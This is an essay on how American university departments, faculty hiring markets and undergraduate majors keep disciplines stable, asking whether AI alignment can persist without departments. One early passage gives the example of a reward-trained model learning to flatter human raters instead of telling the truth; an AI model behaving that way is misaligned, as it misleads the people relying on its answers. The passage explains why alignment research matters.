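# How departmental labor markets stabilize disciplines, and what AI alignment lacks without them

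## The American university department and the question about alignment

An academic discipline, in the American sense, is a field of study such as physics, history or sociology that has its own department at many colleges and universities. The list of disciplines changes much more slowly than the ideas inside them. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott traced this stability to how American universities hire professors and teach undergraduates.

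AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Universities generally have no alignment department, and alignment researchers work in AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and computer science departments. Abbott's argument therefore raises the question of whether a research field can hold together for decades when no department hires people as members of that field, or whether it ends up as a specialty within another discipline.

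### Inside a sociology department

Sociology is a good example because one of its own members, Jerry Jacobs, counted its programs in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013). A university's sociology department employs its sociologists, teaches the subject and awards degrees in it. Undergraduates who choose sociology as their main subject, or "major", graduate with a bachelor's degree in it. Some departments also train doctoral students, who hope to become professors. In 2009, by Jacobs's count, 1,039 American institutions offered a bachelor's degree in sociology and 112 offered a PhD, so roughly nine in ten of the institutions that teach the subject have to hire sociologists trained elsewhere.

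Suppose a sociology professor who studies the family retires. The funded position, called a faculty line, remains, and the department asks the dean for permission to fill it. If the dean agrees, a committee of sociologists advertises the job and interviews a few candidates, and the department votes. The department may hire someone who studies organizations or crime instead of the family, but it will very rarely hire an economist. It keeps the line more by custom than by right, since a dean who thinks sociology has too few students can refuse the request and spend the money on another department.

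The new hire usually starts as an assistant professor on the tenure track, a probationary period of about six years. At the end, the senior members of the department vote again, this time on the candidate's publications, teaching, and letters from experts at other universities. The candidate either has to leave or gets tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only for grave cause or in a financial emergency. The experts who write the letters are nearly always sociologists too. Jacobs thinks a field loses something when it shares a department, partly because a chair from a neighboring discipline does not know whom to ask for tenure letters or how far to trust a letter of recommendation.

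A field can be intellectually distinguished and still lack all this. Jacobs gives the example of astronomy, in which 119 institutions offered a bachelor's degree in 2009, against 812 for physics. A college can do without an astronomy department much more easily than without a physics department. Jacobs judges how established a discipline is by how many institutions have a degree-granting department in it, so astronomy counts as weakly established. A field can also be an accepted discipline without being intellectually unified. Krishnan (2009), in *What are Academic Disciplines?*, listed six marks of a discipline, among them an object of study, a body of theory and a set of methods. Krishnan concedes that English literature has neither a unifying method nor a stable object, yet everyone counts it as a discipline. The last mark is institutional and consists of taught subjects, departments and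 professional associations. Krishnan suggests that it may matter most, because without it a field cannot reproduce itself from one generation to the next.

Campuses don't always fit the definition neatly. Jacobs checked the websites of 383 colleges and universities and found a separate sociology department at about half of them. Another 30 percent combined sociology with another field, most often anthropology, and the remaining 20 percent did not offer it. Most large universities also have research centers, where people from several departments work on a topic such as aging or climate. A center can raise money and run projects, but its professors normally hold their positions in departments.

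### How the structure formed, 1870–1910

American colleges before the Civil War had little use for specialists. According to Levine (2024), in *Research & Teaching*, they taught received knowledge almost exclusively and ended the curriculum with a course in moral philosophy. The University of Berlin, founded in 1810, instead combined teaching with research. Over the nineteenth century, nearly ten thousand American students attended German universities and brought home books, instruments and new credentials. One of them, Daniel Coit Gilman, became the first president of Johns Hopkins University in 1876. Gilman's admirers called it "Göttingen at Baltimore," but Levine thinks the label is misleading. Gilman had to satisfy local patrons and constituents, so the university paired German research with an undergraduate college on the English model. Stanford and the University of Chicago soon followed.

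*The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint, Proctor and colleagues, 2012) gives the conventional sociological account, in which the disciplines were established in American universities between 1870 and 1910 and the department structure was an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. Early departments were not very collegial. *History of Social Sciences at the University of Chicago*, a text from a 1954 report to the Ford Foundation, describes departments under a single "head" who ranked above even the other professors, ran the department's club or seminar and edited its journal. The instructors below the head were ranked in twelve grades.

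Abbott named three conditions that explain why this happened in the United States, according to *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014), a university seminar's blog post on the relevant chapter. Universities were numerous and decentralized. Faculty employment grew faster than it ever has since. Occupations that wanted the standing of professions began to require a degree before students could enter professional school.

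Each condition would have favored departments. No ministry assigned professors to posts, so a university in Wisconsin and one in Maryland needed a common way to describe the person they wanted, such as "a chemist" or "a historian." Rapid growth let graduates of the first doctoral programs find jobs at other universities, where they set up departments like the ones that had trained them. Professional schools that required a college degree supplied students, because future lawyers had to spend several years studying other subjects, which arts and sciences professors could teach.

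The causal claim is still hard to test because the three conditions came together only once, in one country. The seminar post objects that Abbott alluded to other structures that might have arisen but developed none of them far enough to compare. It suggests that the explanation may be simpler, and that professors defended territory they had gained control of. The two explanations are compatible. Professors everywhere presumably wanted to protect their positions, and Abbott's conditions would help explain why American professors did so through departments.

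Jacobs concludes that disciplines in their present form date from the Second World War at the earliest. In 1936, a generation after the structure had supposedly settled, most departments were so small that they barely counted as departments. About 55 percent of colleges offered sociology. Among those with a separate sociology department, 49 percent employed one sociologist and more than 70 percent employed one or two. The largest department in the country had ten professors. The most common department size was also one person in mathematics and economics, and two in biology.

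This matters for Abbott's argument, because a department of one cannot choose its own successor or hold a tenure vote, so somebody else, probably the president or a dean, must have done much of the hiring. But several hundred colleges that each want one sociologist already make up a job market, and that half of the mechanism could have worked long before departments were large. The most reasonable reading is that the names and the market came first, by about 1910, and that departments able to run their own affairs became common only with the expansion after 1945. The American Sociological Association grew from about 1,000 members in 1936 to 3,500 in 1950 and over 14,000 in 2007, which gives a rough idea of the scale of that expansion.

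### The European chair

Americans who admired German universities organized their own differently, a result that *Reconstructing the University* calls a "productive misunderstanding." In a German university, a senior professor who held a chair represented an entire discipline, and junior staff worked under the professor much like apprentices. The American department had room for several specialists side by side, each of whom could build a career by developing a specialty. A young American chemist could rise to full professor while the older chemists stayed in their posts, whereas a German chemist generally had to wait for a chair.

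The two systems also admit new fields in different ways. Krishnan, writing in Britain, says the usual way to found a new discipline is to create a professorial chair in it at an established university. In the American system, a field becomes a discipline only when hundreds of institutions decide they need a department of it, which is much harder to bring about and much harder to undo.

Historians have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. Thomas Bender (1997), in *Politics, Intellect, and the American University*, argued that two features of American universities would have struck a European visitor between the wars. They combined advanced research with undergraduate teaching, and a great many of them followed local opportunities rather than a national policy. Bender thought these features left more room for innovation and new disciplines, whereas Abbott counts the same decentralization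 among the reasons the disciplines became fixed. Both could be right, because starting a program and spreading it to other universities are different steps. Any American university with a willing donor can start a program in almost anything, and no central authority can stop it or make other universities copy it. If they don't copy it, few departments will have jobs for its graduates.

### Abbott's explanation

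Most of *Chaos of Disciplines* is about ideas. Its main thesis is that disciplines divide over a few basic oppositions, such as quantitative against qualitative work, and that each side then divides over the same opposition again, repeating the pattern at every scale like a fractal. If sociology and political science both contain the whole set of oppositions, the oppositions cannot be what keeps the two apart, so Abbott needed another explanation for why the borders between disciplines stay where they are.

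Abbott's explanation is social. Disciplines organize both the national job market for faculty and the inside of each university, an arrangement Abbott calls dual institutionalization, and each side supports the other. If a university abolished its sociology department and moved the staff into a new school of human problems, its doctoral students would still have to apply to sociology departments elsewhere, but without a sociology degree. Its undergraduates would lose a major that other colleges offer. Few universities try this, because they would bear these disadvantages alone while the rest of the system carried on as before. The result is what Abbott, quoted in the seminar post, calls "flexibly stable disciplines, surrounded by a perpetual hazy buzz of interdisciplinarity." The buzz persists because interdisciplinary work tends to form around problems, which have life cycles, while disciplines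 are broad enough to outlive any one problem.

### Why alignment is a test case

The field of alignment formed around a problem. A developer trains an AI system by rewarding some kinds of behavior, and the system may learn something slightly different from what the developer intended. For instance, a model that is rewarded when human raters like its answers may learn to flatter the raters instead of telling them the truth. Alignment researchers try to detect such mismatches and find training methods that avoid them. "AI safety" is a broader label that usually includes other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, and many surveys and directories count AI safety researchers without identifying those who work on alignment.

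When a computer science professor who works on alignment retires, the position still belongs to computer science. The search committee may look for another alignment researcher, especially if the subject is attracting students and grants that year, or it may decide that the department is short of people in databases. If it hires in databases, the university loses an alignment professor through an ordinary hiring decision.

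Money and prestige alone do not make a field a discipline. When Jacobs was writing, translational science, the effort to turn laboratory biology into treatments, had new journals, scholarly societies and research institutes. The University of Pennsylvania was opening a $370 million complex whose institute had over 800 investigators. Jacobs still declined to call translational science a discipline, because he could find no departments, PhD programs or undergraduate degrees in it.

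A field in this position can survive, however. Demography, the statistical study of populations, has a long-standing association and respected journals, but Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it and only a handful of doctoral programs. Demographers who want to be professors mostly find jobs in departments of sociology, economics or public health. Others work for the Census Bureau or the World Health Organization. Alignment researchers are in a similar position, with AI companies taking the place of the Census Bureau. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the United States has to count its population every ten years, and it is less clear what would oblige an AI company to keep employing alignment researchers.

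## The national hiring market for faculty

The national job market is the easier half of Abbott's dual institutionalization to test, because universities list their professors publicly and dissertation databases record who earned which degree and where.

### How departments trade graduates

A sociology department trains doctoral students, and sociology departments at other universities hire them. In the data that Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compiled for *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring* (2026), which covers professors at American universities that grant PhDs, only 1.9 percent of sociologists work in the department that gave them their degree. The share is 1.5 percent in political science and 1.2 percent in history. A department therefore depends on its counterparts at other universities to hire its students and to train its future colleagues.

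A university that closes its sociology department strands its own doctoral students but has little effect on other universities, which have many other places to hire from and to place their graduates. The next year's applicants see what has happened and enroll elsewhere. The professors may also find it harder to move, because hiring committees will wonder whether they have kept up with the field. The program would decline even if its research and teaching were as good as before.

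Graduate students adjust to the same market. Abbott argued that labor market pressure keeps people in a discipline from diversifying much. The seminar post on Abbott's chapter describes this as puzzling, given the often-heard claim that an unusual combination of skills helps a candidate. Such a combination probably helps with one employer and hurts with most others. A student who must apply to forty departments does better with a dissertation that all forty recognize as sociology than with one that suits a single department perfectly.

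In *Professionalization in the academy*, Menand (2009) described disciplines as behaving like professions, in that their members decide who may enter, who gets promoted and who has to leave. A history department decides who is qualified to teach history without consulting the mayor, the alumni or the physicists. Menand concluded that a discipline's most important function is "the production of the producers," ahead of the production of knowledge. The philosopher Stephen Turner has gone further and likened disciplines to cartels.

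Menand thought the length of doctoral training tightened the bond between scholars and their disciplines. A lawyer qualifies in three years and a physician in four, while the median humanities PhD took nine years as a registered student. Someone who has spent that long earning the degree has a strong interest in keeping faculty jobs open only to people who hold it.

Abbott's mechanism protects the label under which universities advertise jobs, but not the number of jobs. Menand cited a Berkeley survey of people who earned English PhDs between 1982 and 1985. By 1995, 53 percent had tenure and another 5 percent were on the tenure track, so about two in five had left the profession as most people understand it. Between 1989 and 1996, the number of advertised starting positions fell by 11 percent in history and 37 percent in political science, yet universities awarded more PhDs every year. The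 departments kept their names and hiring rules throughout.

An oversupply of PhDs also makes it easier for departments to exclude outsiders. A hiring committee choosing among two hundred qualified historians loses very little by ignoring anthropologists.

### A small model of the lock-in

A toy model, not taken from Abbott, illustrates how strong the trap is and what would weaken it. Suppose every university trains some PhDs and must choose between an old department label and a new one, and let p be the share of universities that already use the new label. A graduate has a full chance of a job wherever the department's label matches the diploma, and a fraction r of that chance elsewhere. Committees never hire across labels if r is 0 and ignore labels if r is 1.

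A graduate with the new label then has prospects of p + (1 − p)r, and a graduate with the old label has prospects of (1 − p) + pr. The difference between them is (2p − 1)(1 − r), which is negative as long as fewer than half of universities have switched. Let w be the weight a university puts on placing its graduates, and let v be whatever it gains locally from the new label, such as a better curriculum or a donor's gift. Switching pays when

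v + w(2p − 1)(1 − r) > 0,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 − v / (2w(1 − r)).

With v = 0.2 and w = 1, if committees rarely hire across labels (r = 0.2), a university should switch only after 37.5 percent of the others have. The first university to switch would gain 0.2 from the new label but lose 0.8 in placement. All universities would be better off by 0.2 if they switched together, but none has a reason to go first. At r = 0.6 the threshold falls to 25 percent. At r = 0.8 it reaches zero because the first university to switch breaks even, and with a slightly larger gain the new label could spread one university at a time. Whether disciplines are locked in therefore depends heavily on how often committees hire across labels.

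It also depends on w, and Menand gives reasons to doubt that w is large for the people who run universities. Departments traditionally kept poor records of where their students ended up. Graduate students also teach cheaply while enrolled, so a university benefits from them whether or not they later find jobs. If w is only 0.25, the threshold is zero even at r = 0.2. A dean who controls the money for positions and cares little about placement could reorganize departments fairly freely.

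The professors in those departments care much more. Their reputations depend partly on where their students get jobs, and they can make a reorganization slow and unpleasant. So the lock-in is probably stronger at universities where professors have a real say over the structure than at those where administrators can act alone.

The model also leaves out the hierarchy among universities. *Solidarity and Hierarchy in Academic Job Markets* (Healy, 2003) discusses research that sorted each discipline's departments into three classes by how they exchange job candidates. The top departments hire one another's graduates and supply graduates to the departments below them, but do not hire from those departments. This pattern appeared in every discipline studied and was strongest in economics.

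If that is right, counting universities is the wrong way to measure p, because a new field's prospects may depend more on which universities adopt it than on how many do. If a dozen leading departments adopted a new label together, they would keep much of their market, since they mostly hire from each other, and the departments below them would have to decide whether to keep hiring from them. Fifty lower-ranked departments adopting the label together would have much less effect.

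### How closed the disciplines are

Credential closure means hiring only people with a degree in the hiring field. It corresponds to an r near zero in the model. Nobody seems to have measured r directly, which would require records of all applicants for faculty jobs, including those whom committees rejected.

Professors who have sat on hiring committees tend to think a candidate's chance of being hired in another discipline is low. *More on Going to Graduate School* (2011), an academic's blog post, held that it is nearly impossible to persuade most historians to hire someone with an anthropology degree, or most anthropologists to hire someone with a history degree. The post attributes this to competition: when hundreds of well-qualified people apply, irritating one judge is enough to eliminate a candidate, and an unorthodox degree irritates somebody in most searches.

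This would produce a good deal of closure without any rule against outsiders or much individual prejudice. Suppose a committee has five members, each with a one-in-five chance of objecting to an outsider's degree, and a single objection sinks the application. The outsider gets past the committee about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and so has about a third of an insider's chance, even though on average four of the five members have no objection.

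In *Interdisciplinarity: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Jerry Jacobs and Scott Frickel used a 2004 national survey of faculty to examine the outcome of hiring. More than 90 percent of the professors in economics, sociology and political science held their degree in the field they taught, compared with 58 percent in computer science. Much of that gap probably exists because universities began founding computer science departments in the 1960s, so many of the older professors in 2004 had finished their training before a computer science PhD was widely available.

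Jacobs and Frickel also found that applied fields now train their own faculty, whereas Abbott had expected them to keep hiring from the traditional disciplines. Those disciplines would then have kept a second job market for their graduates, and the applied fields would have stayed dependent on them. The finding counts against Abbott's forecast but in a way supports the mechanism behind it, because a field seems able to close its job market to outsiders over time if it has enough departments.

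### Records of 107,039 professors

The best evidence on closure today is the dataset that Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore assembled. It covers 107,039 tenured and tenure-track professors in 12,832 departments at PhD-granting American universities between 2011 and 2023. They took each professor's job history from a commercial census of faculty. The census did not include the department that awarded the degree, so they added it from dissertation records, researcher profiles and the affiliations on published papers. They then assigned every department to one or more of 116 fields.

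About 40 percent of professors had more than one field, through either their degree or their job, so the share of cross-field hires depends heavily on how they are defined. The main analysis counts only people who moved into an entirely new set of fields, so it includes a computer science PhD who joins a biology department but not one who joins a joint department of computer science and biology. By this strict definition, 37 percent of professors work outside the field of their PhD. Under a looser definition, which counts anyone who added at least one new field, the share is about half of the people hired after 2011.

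The 37 percent figure is weaker evidence against closure than it first appears, because it depends on how finely the academy is divided. A move from the humanities to engineering counts as a change of field under any classification, but a move from cell biology to molecular biology counts only if the classification separates the two. Splitting a category can add cross-field hires but can't remove any, so the share can only go up as the categories get finer. When Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore grouped the 116 fields into ten broad domains, the share fell from 37 to 17 percent, because more than half of the people who changed fields had stayed within the same domain.

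The effect is clearest in biology. Molecular biology and cell biology each hire 82 percent of their professors from other fields, but the natural sciences as a whole hire only 18 percent of theirs from outside the natural sciences. The life sciences have many department names and hire fairly freely among them.

The relevant categories for Abbott's argument are the large departments that exist at most universities. For each field, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore computed an import rate, the share of its professors with PhDs from other fields, and an export rate, the share of its PhD graduates in faculty jobs who work in other fields. The last column below gives the share of professors who work in the department that trained them.

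| Field | Import rate | Export rate | Trained in the same department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 14% | 4% | 34.9% |
| Political science | 18% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Social work | 21% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Sociology | 22% | 30% | 1.9% |
| Economics | 22% | 43% | 2.3% |
| Computer science | 28% | 31% | 6.0% |
| History | 38% | 46% | 1.2% |
| Information science | 70% | 57% | 4.6% |
| Public policy | 81% | 78% | 4.3% |
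| Gender studies | 84% | 65% | 0.0% |
| International affairs | 96% | 84% | 1.6% |

Economics, sociology and political science fill around four in five of their positions with people who hold PhDs in the same discipline. The share was 90 percent or more in the 2004 survey, but the difference does not show that these disciplines have opened up. The newer data put criminology and agricultural economics in separate fields, for instance, while a broader scheme might count them as sociology and economics. Errors in the records also lower the measured share. If 90 percent of economists had economics degrees and the records had the wrong degree field for one professor in ten, the measured share would be about 81 percent.

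Closure in the large disciplines is incomplete but still very strong. People with economics PhDs hold 78 percent of the faculty jobs in economics. If departments ignored degrees when hiring, economics PhDs would hold about 3 percent of those jobs, which is their share of all professors in the dataset.

In computer science, 72 percent of professors were trained in the field, compared with 58 percent in 2004. The two sources cover different institutions and use different categories, so the size of the increase means little, but one would expect an increase as the founding generation retires. Much of the remaining exchange is with computer engineering and electrical engineering, which train a large part of computer science's faculty and also hire its graduates. Because many of the 28 percent trained elsewhere are engineers, that figure offers only limited encouragement to an alignment researcher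 with a PhD in philosophy or psychology.

The applied fields vary. Nursing and social work are about as closed as the old social sciences, or more so, which agrees with Jacobs and Frickel. Nursing is closed in an unusual way, because over a third of its professors work in the department where they trained, and it depends much less than sociology does on a national exchange of graduates. Public policy schools, by contrast, still hire four-fifths of their professors from other fields.

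### Fields that hire other fields' graduates

Gender studies and international affairs have departments, faculty positions and PhDs, but they fill most of their positions with people who don't have a PhD in the field. Of the 489 international affairs professors in the dataset, around 20 have a PhD in international affairs. About 100 people with that PhD are professors in other fields, so a shortage of graduates doesn't fully explain the low number. Of the 147 gender studies professors, about 24 have a PhD in gender studies.

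Some of this may fade with time. The figures cover everyone who held a position, and around two in five of the professors in the dataset were already in their jobs when the records began in 2011. A young field would have had few PhDs of its own to hire by then. Gender studies departments did hire their own graduates faster, about three years after the PhD compared with five and a half for outsiders, although the numbers are tiny. For now, neither field has a job market that its own PhDs can count on. A university that founded an alignment department could easily end up in the same position, with a staff of computer scientists and philosophers and no particular preference for people with alignment PhDs.

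For every 100 economics professors, by contrast, economics places 39 more PhDs in other fields than it hires from them. Most of the PhDs who leave go to departments of management, finance, business administration and public policy, which send comparatively few of their own to economics.

This one-sided hiring makes an established label harder to displace. In the model above, r was the same in both directions. Suppose instead that old-label graduates have 0.8 of the usual chance of being hired by new-label departments, while new-label graduates have 0.2 of the usual chance at old-label departments. With v = 0.2 and w = 1 as before, the share of universities that must have switched before switching is worthwhile rises from 37.5 to 60 percent. Students have little reason to take the new degree when the old one gives them access to both sets of jobs.

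### Porous borders and Abbott's claim

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore set out to test the theory, different from Abbott's, that each field is a separate labor market with its own supply and demand, and that a field training too many PhDs exports the surplus to its neighbors. Such a field would import little because it has plenty of candidates at home, so fields with high export rates should have low import rates.

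They found the opposite. Across the 116 fields, import and export rates have a correlation of 0.88, so fields that send many graduates elsewhere also hire many outsiders. They compare this to trade between countries that sell each other different models of car. They see fields as overlapping regions on a map of research topics, with people crossing in both directions wherever two regions meet. Two other results fit this view. Hiring between fields drops by 64 percent for each standard deviation of distance between their publications. Larger fields also have lower import and export rates, which makes sense if a large region has more interior relative to its border, though the size effect is fairly weak, with correlations of about −0.38 and −0.37.

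Part of the 0.88 correlation is arithmetic, because both rates depend on the number of people who earn a PhD in a field and then get hired in it. Computer science has 4,642 professors, and 4,813 professors across all fields have computer science PhDs. About 3,340 people belong to both groups, so the import rate is 1 − 3,340/4,642, or 28 percent, and the export rate is 1 − 3,340/4,813, or 31 percent. Whenever a field places roughly as many professors as it hires, the two rates must be close. The correlation mainly shows that most fields are roughly in balance and that they differ widely in how many of their own graduates they keep. This is still enough to reject the surplus theory, which requires large imbalances.

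It is consistent with Abbott, who claimed that the same departments exist at most universities and that each one hires mainly from its counterparts, not that surpluses drive hiring across fields. His claim could be true whether the remaining hires flow in one direction or both. The import rates of the large disciplines test it more directly, and they support it reasonably well. The openness of the life sciences is harder to reconcile with it. A biochemist can apply to half a dozen kinds of department, so an individual department label there ought to be fairly easy to replace, and the stable unit may be something like "biology" as a whole.

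### What it costs to cross

Faculty who changed fields took an average of 7.1 years from the PhD to their first tenure-track position, compared with 5.4 years for everyone else. The difference before rounding was about 1.8 years. The wait was significantly longer for those who changed fields in 38 fields and significantly shorter in none. In sociology it was 5.1 years compared with 3.7, and in computer science 6.0 compared with 4.9. The difference was smaller in economics, at 3.6 years compared with 3.2.

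Some of the extra time goes into postdoctoral positions, temporary research jobs that many scientists hold after the PhD. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced these for about a quarter of their sample, using a language model to search public records. Of the cross-field hires who had held a postdoc, 34 percent did it in their eventual field, and about a quarter did one that overlapped the old field or the new one. For these people the postdoc probably served as a second credential. Another quarter stayed in their old field until they were hired, and the rest did the postdoc in a third field.

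The delay suggests that outsiders face a higher bar, and it understates the barrier because the data include only people who were hired. An anthropologist who applied to history departments for five years and then joined a consulting firm does not appear in them. Cross-field hires also published 6.3 percent more papers in their first five years on the job than colleagues of similar career age at similarly prestigious universities. If committees demand more of outsiders, the ones they hire should be somewhat better on average. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore say they cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that changing fields itself makes people more productive.

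Most professors hired outside their degree field (77.5 percent) did not change what they worked on. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used a language model trained on scientific papers to map 22.5 million publications, with papers on similar topics placed close together. They then used the fields of the 50 nearest papers to judge whether a professor's work before and after the hire was closer to the degree field or the hiring field. Of the cross-field hires, 42.9 percent published work closer to the hiring field both before and after the move, and 34.5 percent published work closer to their degree field both before and after. Only 20 percent changed topics when they changed departments, and the rest fit neither field.

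If the method had sorted people at random, it would have classed around half as unchanged, so the result is unlikely to be noise. It helps explain whom departments hire from other disciplines, since the largest group already did the kind of work the department wanted but had a degree in another field. The credential therefore seems less a test of knowledge than a default requirement, which committees waive when a candidate's publications are close enough to their own. The result also fits Abbott's view that the borders between disciplines are social, since people can cross them without changing their ideas.

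Somewhat surprisingly, among about 33,000 professors who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018, those who started their careers at top-ranked universities had generally done less interdisciplinary doctoral research than those who started elsewhere. The measure of interdisciplinarity is the variety of disciplines that a person's early papers cite, with more weight for less similar disciplines. A paper that draws half of its references from each of two disciplines scores 0.4 if the similarity between them is 0.2, and a paper that cites only one discipline scores zero.

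The disadvantage was greatest for people who trained at a top university and then looked for jobs in their own subfield. Those who moved to a department with a different focus did not face the same disadvantage. One possible explanation is that a sociology department compares a sociologist who works partly in biology with other sociologists and finds less sociology in the application, whereas a department that hires from outside its field has already decided that it wants something different. These figures exclude the humanities and everyone who never got a faculty job, so they can't be used to estimate how many interdisciplinary PhDs gave up.

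Mathematics and computing were a partial exception. Interdisciplinary PhDs in those fields had no general disadvantage at top universities, although those from top programs who stayed in their subfield still faced a penalty. This is mildly encouraging for alignment researchers who combine machine learning with philosophy or economics, if their degree is in computer science.

Top universities were less inclined to hire people with more interdisciplinary training, but these people do not seem to be weaker researchers. They published more than others over the following ten years, with a larger advantage at the top universities, and their papers had about the same citation impact. A department that mainly wanted output would hire more of them, so top departments probably also want something else, such as colleagues whose work their members can judge and who can teach existing courses.

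### Colleges that train no PhDs

Most colleges that teach sociology have no doctoral program in it, so they have no PhDs to place. In the model their w is zero, so any local gain should make them drop the sociology label. They could fold sociology into a school of human problems and still hire sociologists, who need the jobs. Some have gone partway by combining sociology with another field.

If most of them went further and stopped advertising for sociologists, the universities that train sociologists would lose much of their market, and everyone else would be at less of a disadvantage if they left the discipline. The market for graduates cannot explain why most of them keep advertising. It gives doctoral universities a reason to keep their departments only as long as many other colleges want to hire sociologists, which those colleges do mostly because they have undergraduates to teach.

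## Undergraduate majors as the source of faculty positions

Undergraduate teaching is the other half of Abbott's dual institutionalization, and it works in a circle. Students choose a major, and their enrollment helps the department justify faculty positions. At universities with doctoral programs, these professors also supervise PhD students, many of whom support themselves by teaching undergraduates. The new PhDs then take jobs teaching the same major at other colleges.

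The circle depends on colleges offering roughly the same majors. A sociology PhD is useful to a college in Ohio and to one in Oregon because both need someone to teach introductory sociology and research methods. It also depends on new students arriving every fall. A research grant usually runs out after a few years, so it is a poor basis for hiring someone for thirty years.

Abbott observed that Americans have rarely questioned the major system on educational grounds. Axios' *Colleges are upending majors* (2019) describes an exception, a new college at Arizona State University that has no departments and awards degrees combining several disciplines. In defense of majors, The Conversation's *Should college majors be a thing of the past?* cites a review of more than 1,800 articles, which linked majors to mastery of content, critical thinking and higher lifetime earnings. Nearly every American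 graduate has a major, though, so it is hard to know how the same students would have done without one.

The same article gives a more mundane reason why majors last. Each school within a university has its own rules on matters such as admission and credit hours, and a student who wants to combine courses from several schools has to deal with all of them. Abbott's mechanism is another reason, since professors' jobs depend on the major whether or not it is the best way to teach.

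### A program with 100 majors and no professors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a university has an interdisciplinary program in food studies with 100 majors, each of whom takes four courses a year toward the major, for a total of 400 enrollments. Each professor there teaches four courses a year with 25 students in each, or 100 enrollments, and the dean allots one faculty position for every 100 enrollments. The food studies majors therefore create enough teaching for four professors.

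The food studies program has 100 majors but no courses of its own. It publishes a list of approved courses in economics, biology, anthropology and history, and its students enroll evenly across the four departments. Each department can then show the dean 100 extra enrollments and ask for another faculty position. Economics hires an economist, biology hires a biologist, and so on. Food studies still has no faculty positions, and its director is on loan from anthropology.

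A college can easily close such a program, because the students choose other majors, quite possibly in the same four departments, and no professor loses a position. Copying the program is also easy but does little for the field. If 150 colleges copied it, 15,000 students would be majoring in food studies, and there would still be no faculty job for which a food studies PhD was the normal qualification.

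Now suppose the number of majors stays the same, but the university lets the program hire its own professors and teach half of the required courses. The program then has 200 enrollments and therefore two faculty positions. Its professors can advertise for specialists in food studies, judge them for tenure, and request replacements when they leave. If 150 colleges did this, there would be 300 positions. With careers of thirty years, about ten would open each year, enough to employ the graduates of a few small doctoral programs.

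The four departments would lose a total of 200 enrollments, or half a line each, so they have a reason to oppose the change. As a compromise, the dean could credit a quarter of each enrollment to the program that recruited the student. Food studies would then get credit for 100 of its students' 400 enrollments, and one line, without teaching anything. The outcome therefore depends on who teaches the courses and how the university counts enrollments, and hardly at all on how popular the subject is.

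Many real programs resemble the first version. *Beyond Scavenger Hunts and Guided Expeditions* (Monson and Kenyon, 2018) discusses a survey of 408 interdisciplinary programs at 37 liberal arts colleges. In more than half of the programs, most of the affiliated professors held their appointments elsewhere. In nearly one in four, a student could complete the major without taking any courses in the program. Other programs are mixed. The global development studies major described in *Three Ways of Being Interdisciplinary in the Neoliberal University* has four core courses and six electives from across the university.

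This helps explain how interdisciplinary programs could multiply without threatening the departments. According to Monson and Kenyon, the number of degree-granting interdisciplinary programs grew by nearly 250 percent between 1975 and 2000, while undergraduate enrollment grew by 18 percent. A college can start a program for little more than the cost of a director's time if it borrows all the courses from existing departments.

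### How closely faculty positions follow students

Real deans don't allocate faculty lines by formula as strictly as the dean in the example. Cantwell, Grossmann and Lucas (2021), in *The resilience of university departments in the United States*, studied department sizes at 330 universities, most of them research universities, from 2009 to 2018. Departments most often stayed the same size from one year to the next, and the next most common outcome was a gain or loss of one person. Few departments gained or lost more than five.

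Their data on individual departments did not include enrollment, so they tested its effect with national figures for each discipline. Neither the number of bachelor's degrees awarded in a discipline nor its research spending predicted how many people taught it two years later, once they had controlled for how many taught it at the start.

This is evidence against a tight link between student demand and faculty positions, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. Professors at the research universities had held their doctorates for more than twenty years on average, so even a dean who wanted to follow student demand would need much longer than two years to change the makeup of the faculty. Opposite adjustments at individual universities can also cancel out in national totals.

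The recent history of the humanities supports the same conclusion. Schmidt, in *mea culpa there is crisis in humanities*, found that the share of students in the four big humanities majors fell from about 7.5 percent in the 2000s to less than 5 percent, with most of the drop after 2011. Research universities did not cut their humanities departments to match. Cantwell and colleagues found that departments in most broad areas shrank a little after the 2008 recession and then stayed about the same size.

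Tenure partly explains this, because a university can't easily dismiss a historian when students lose interest in history. Students from other majors are also part of the explanation, because a required course can support more faculty positions than a popular major. A mathematics department with few majors can still fill dozens of calculus sections with future engineers, just as the economists in the example taught the food studies students.

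### Which fields grew and which declined

The link with students is easier to see over a longer period. Brint and colleagues used the catalogs of 286 four-year colleges and universities to track 207 fields from 1980 to 2000. They counted a field as present if a college had a department, a larger unit such as a school, or a degree-granting interdisciplinary program in it. They then ranked the fields by how much each had spread and compared this ranking with several others, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

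The spread of a field had a correlation of 0.62 with growth in the number of bachelor's degrees. Its correlations with growth in the salaries of related occupations (0.10) and in National Science Foundation spending (0.21) were not statistically significant. The correlation with gifts of between $100,000 and $1 million was nearly as high as with degrees, at 0.57, although the figures on gifts cover only the 1990s. Gifts of $1 million or more had no clear relationship with the spread of a field, perhaps because they went to a few wealthy universities.

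The correlation of 0.62 probably overstates the influence of students, because more students also graduate in a field when more colleges offer it. Comparing the growth of degrees in the 1980s with the spread of fields in the 1990s reduces this problem and gives a correlation of 0.49, which still suggests that colleges respond to students. Prestigious institutions responded more than others did. Brint and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a college short of applicants would seem to have less choice about what to teach.

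Computer science follows the general pattern. Its degrees rose from 9,965 to 35,713, and its appearances in the sample doubled from 136 to 274. Cognitive science, including neuroscience, went from 6 appearances to 61. But a field's appearances did not always rise with its degrees. Degrees in recreation and leisure studies roughly tripled while the field's appearances fell from 75 to 65, and degrees in industrial engineering doubled while its appearances fell from 77 to 60.

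Funding for research and the arts seems to have mattered less than one might think. Federal funding for the humanities and arts endowments fell by 72 percent after inflation, yet the humanities appeared slightly more often in 2000 than in 1980, and the arts 14 percent more often. Colleges presumably kept these subjects because students still enrolled in them.

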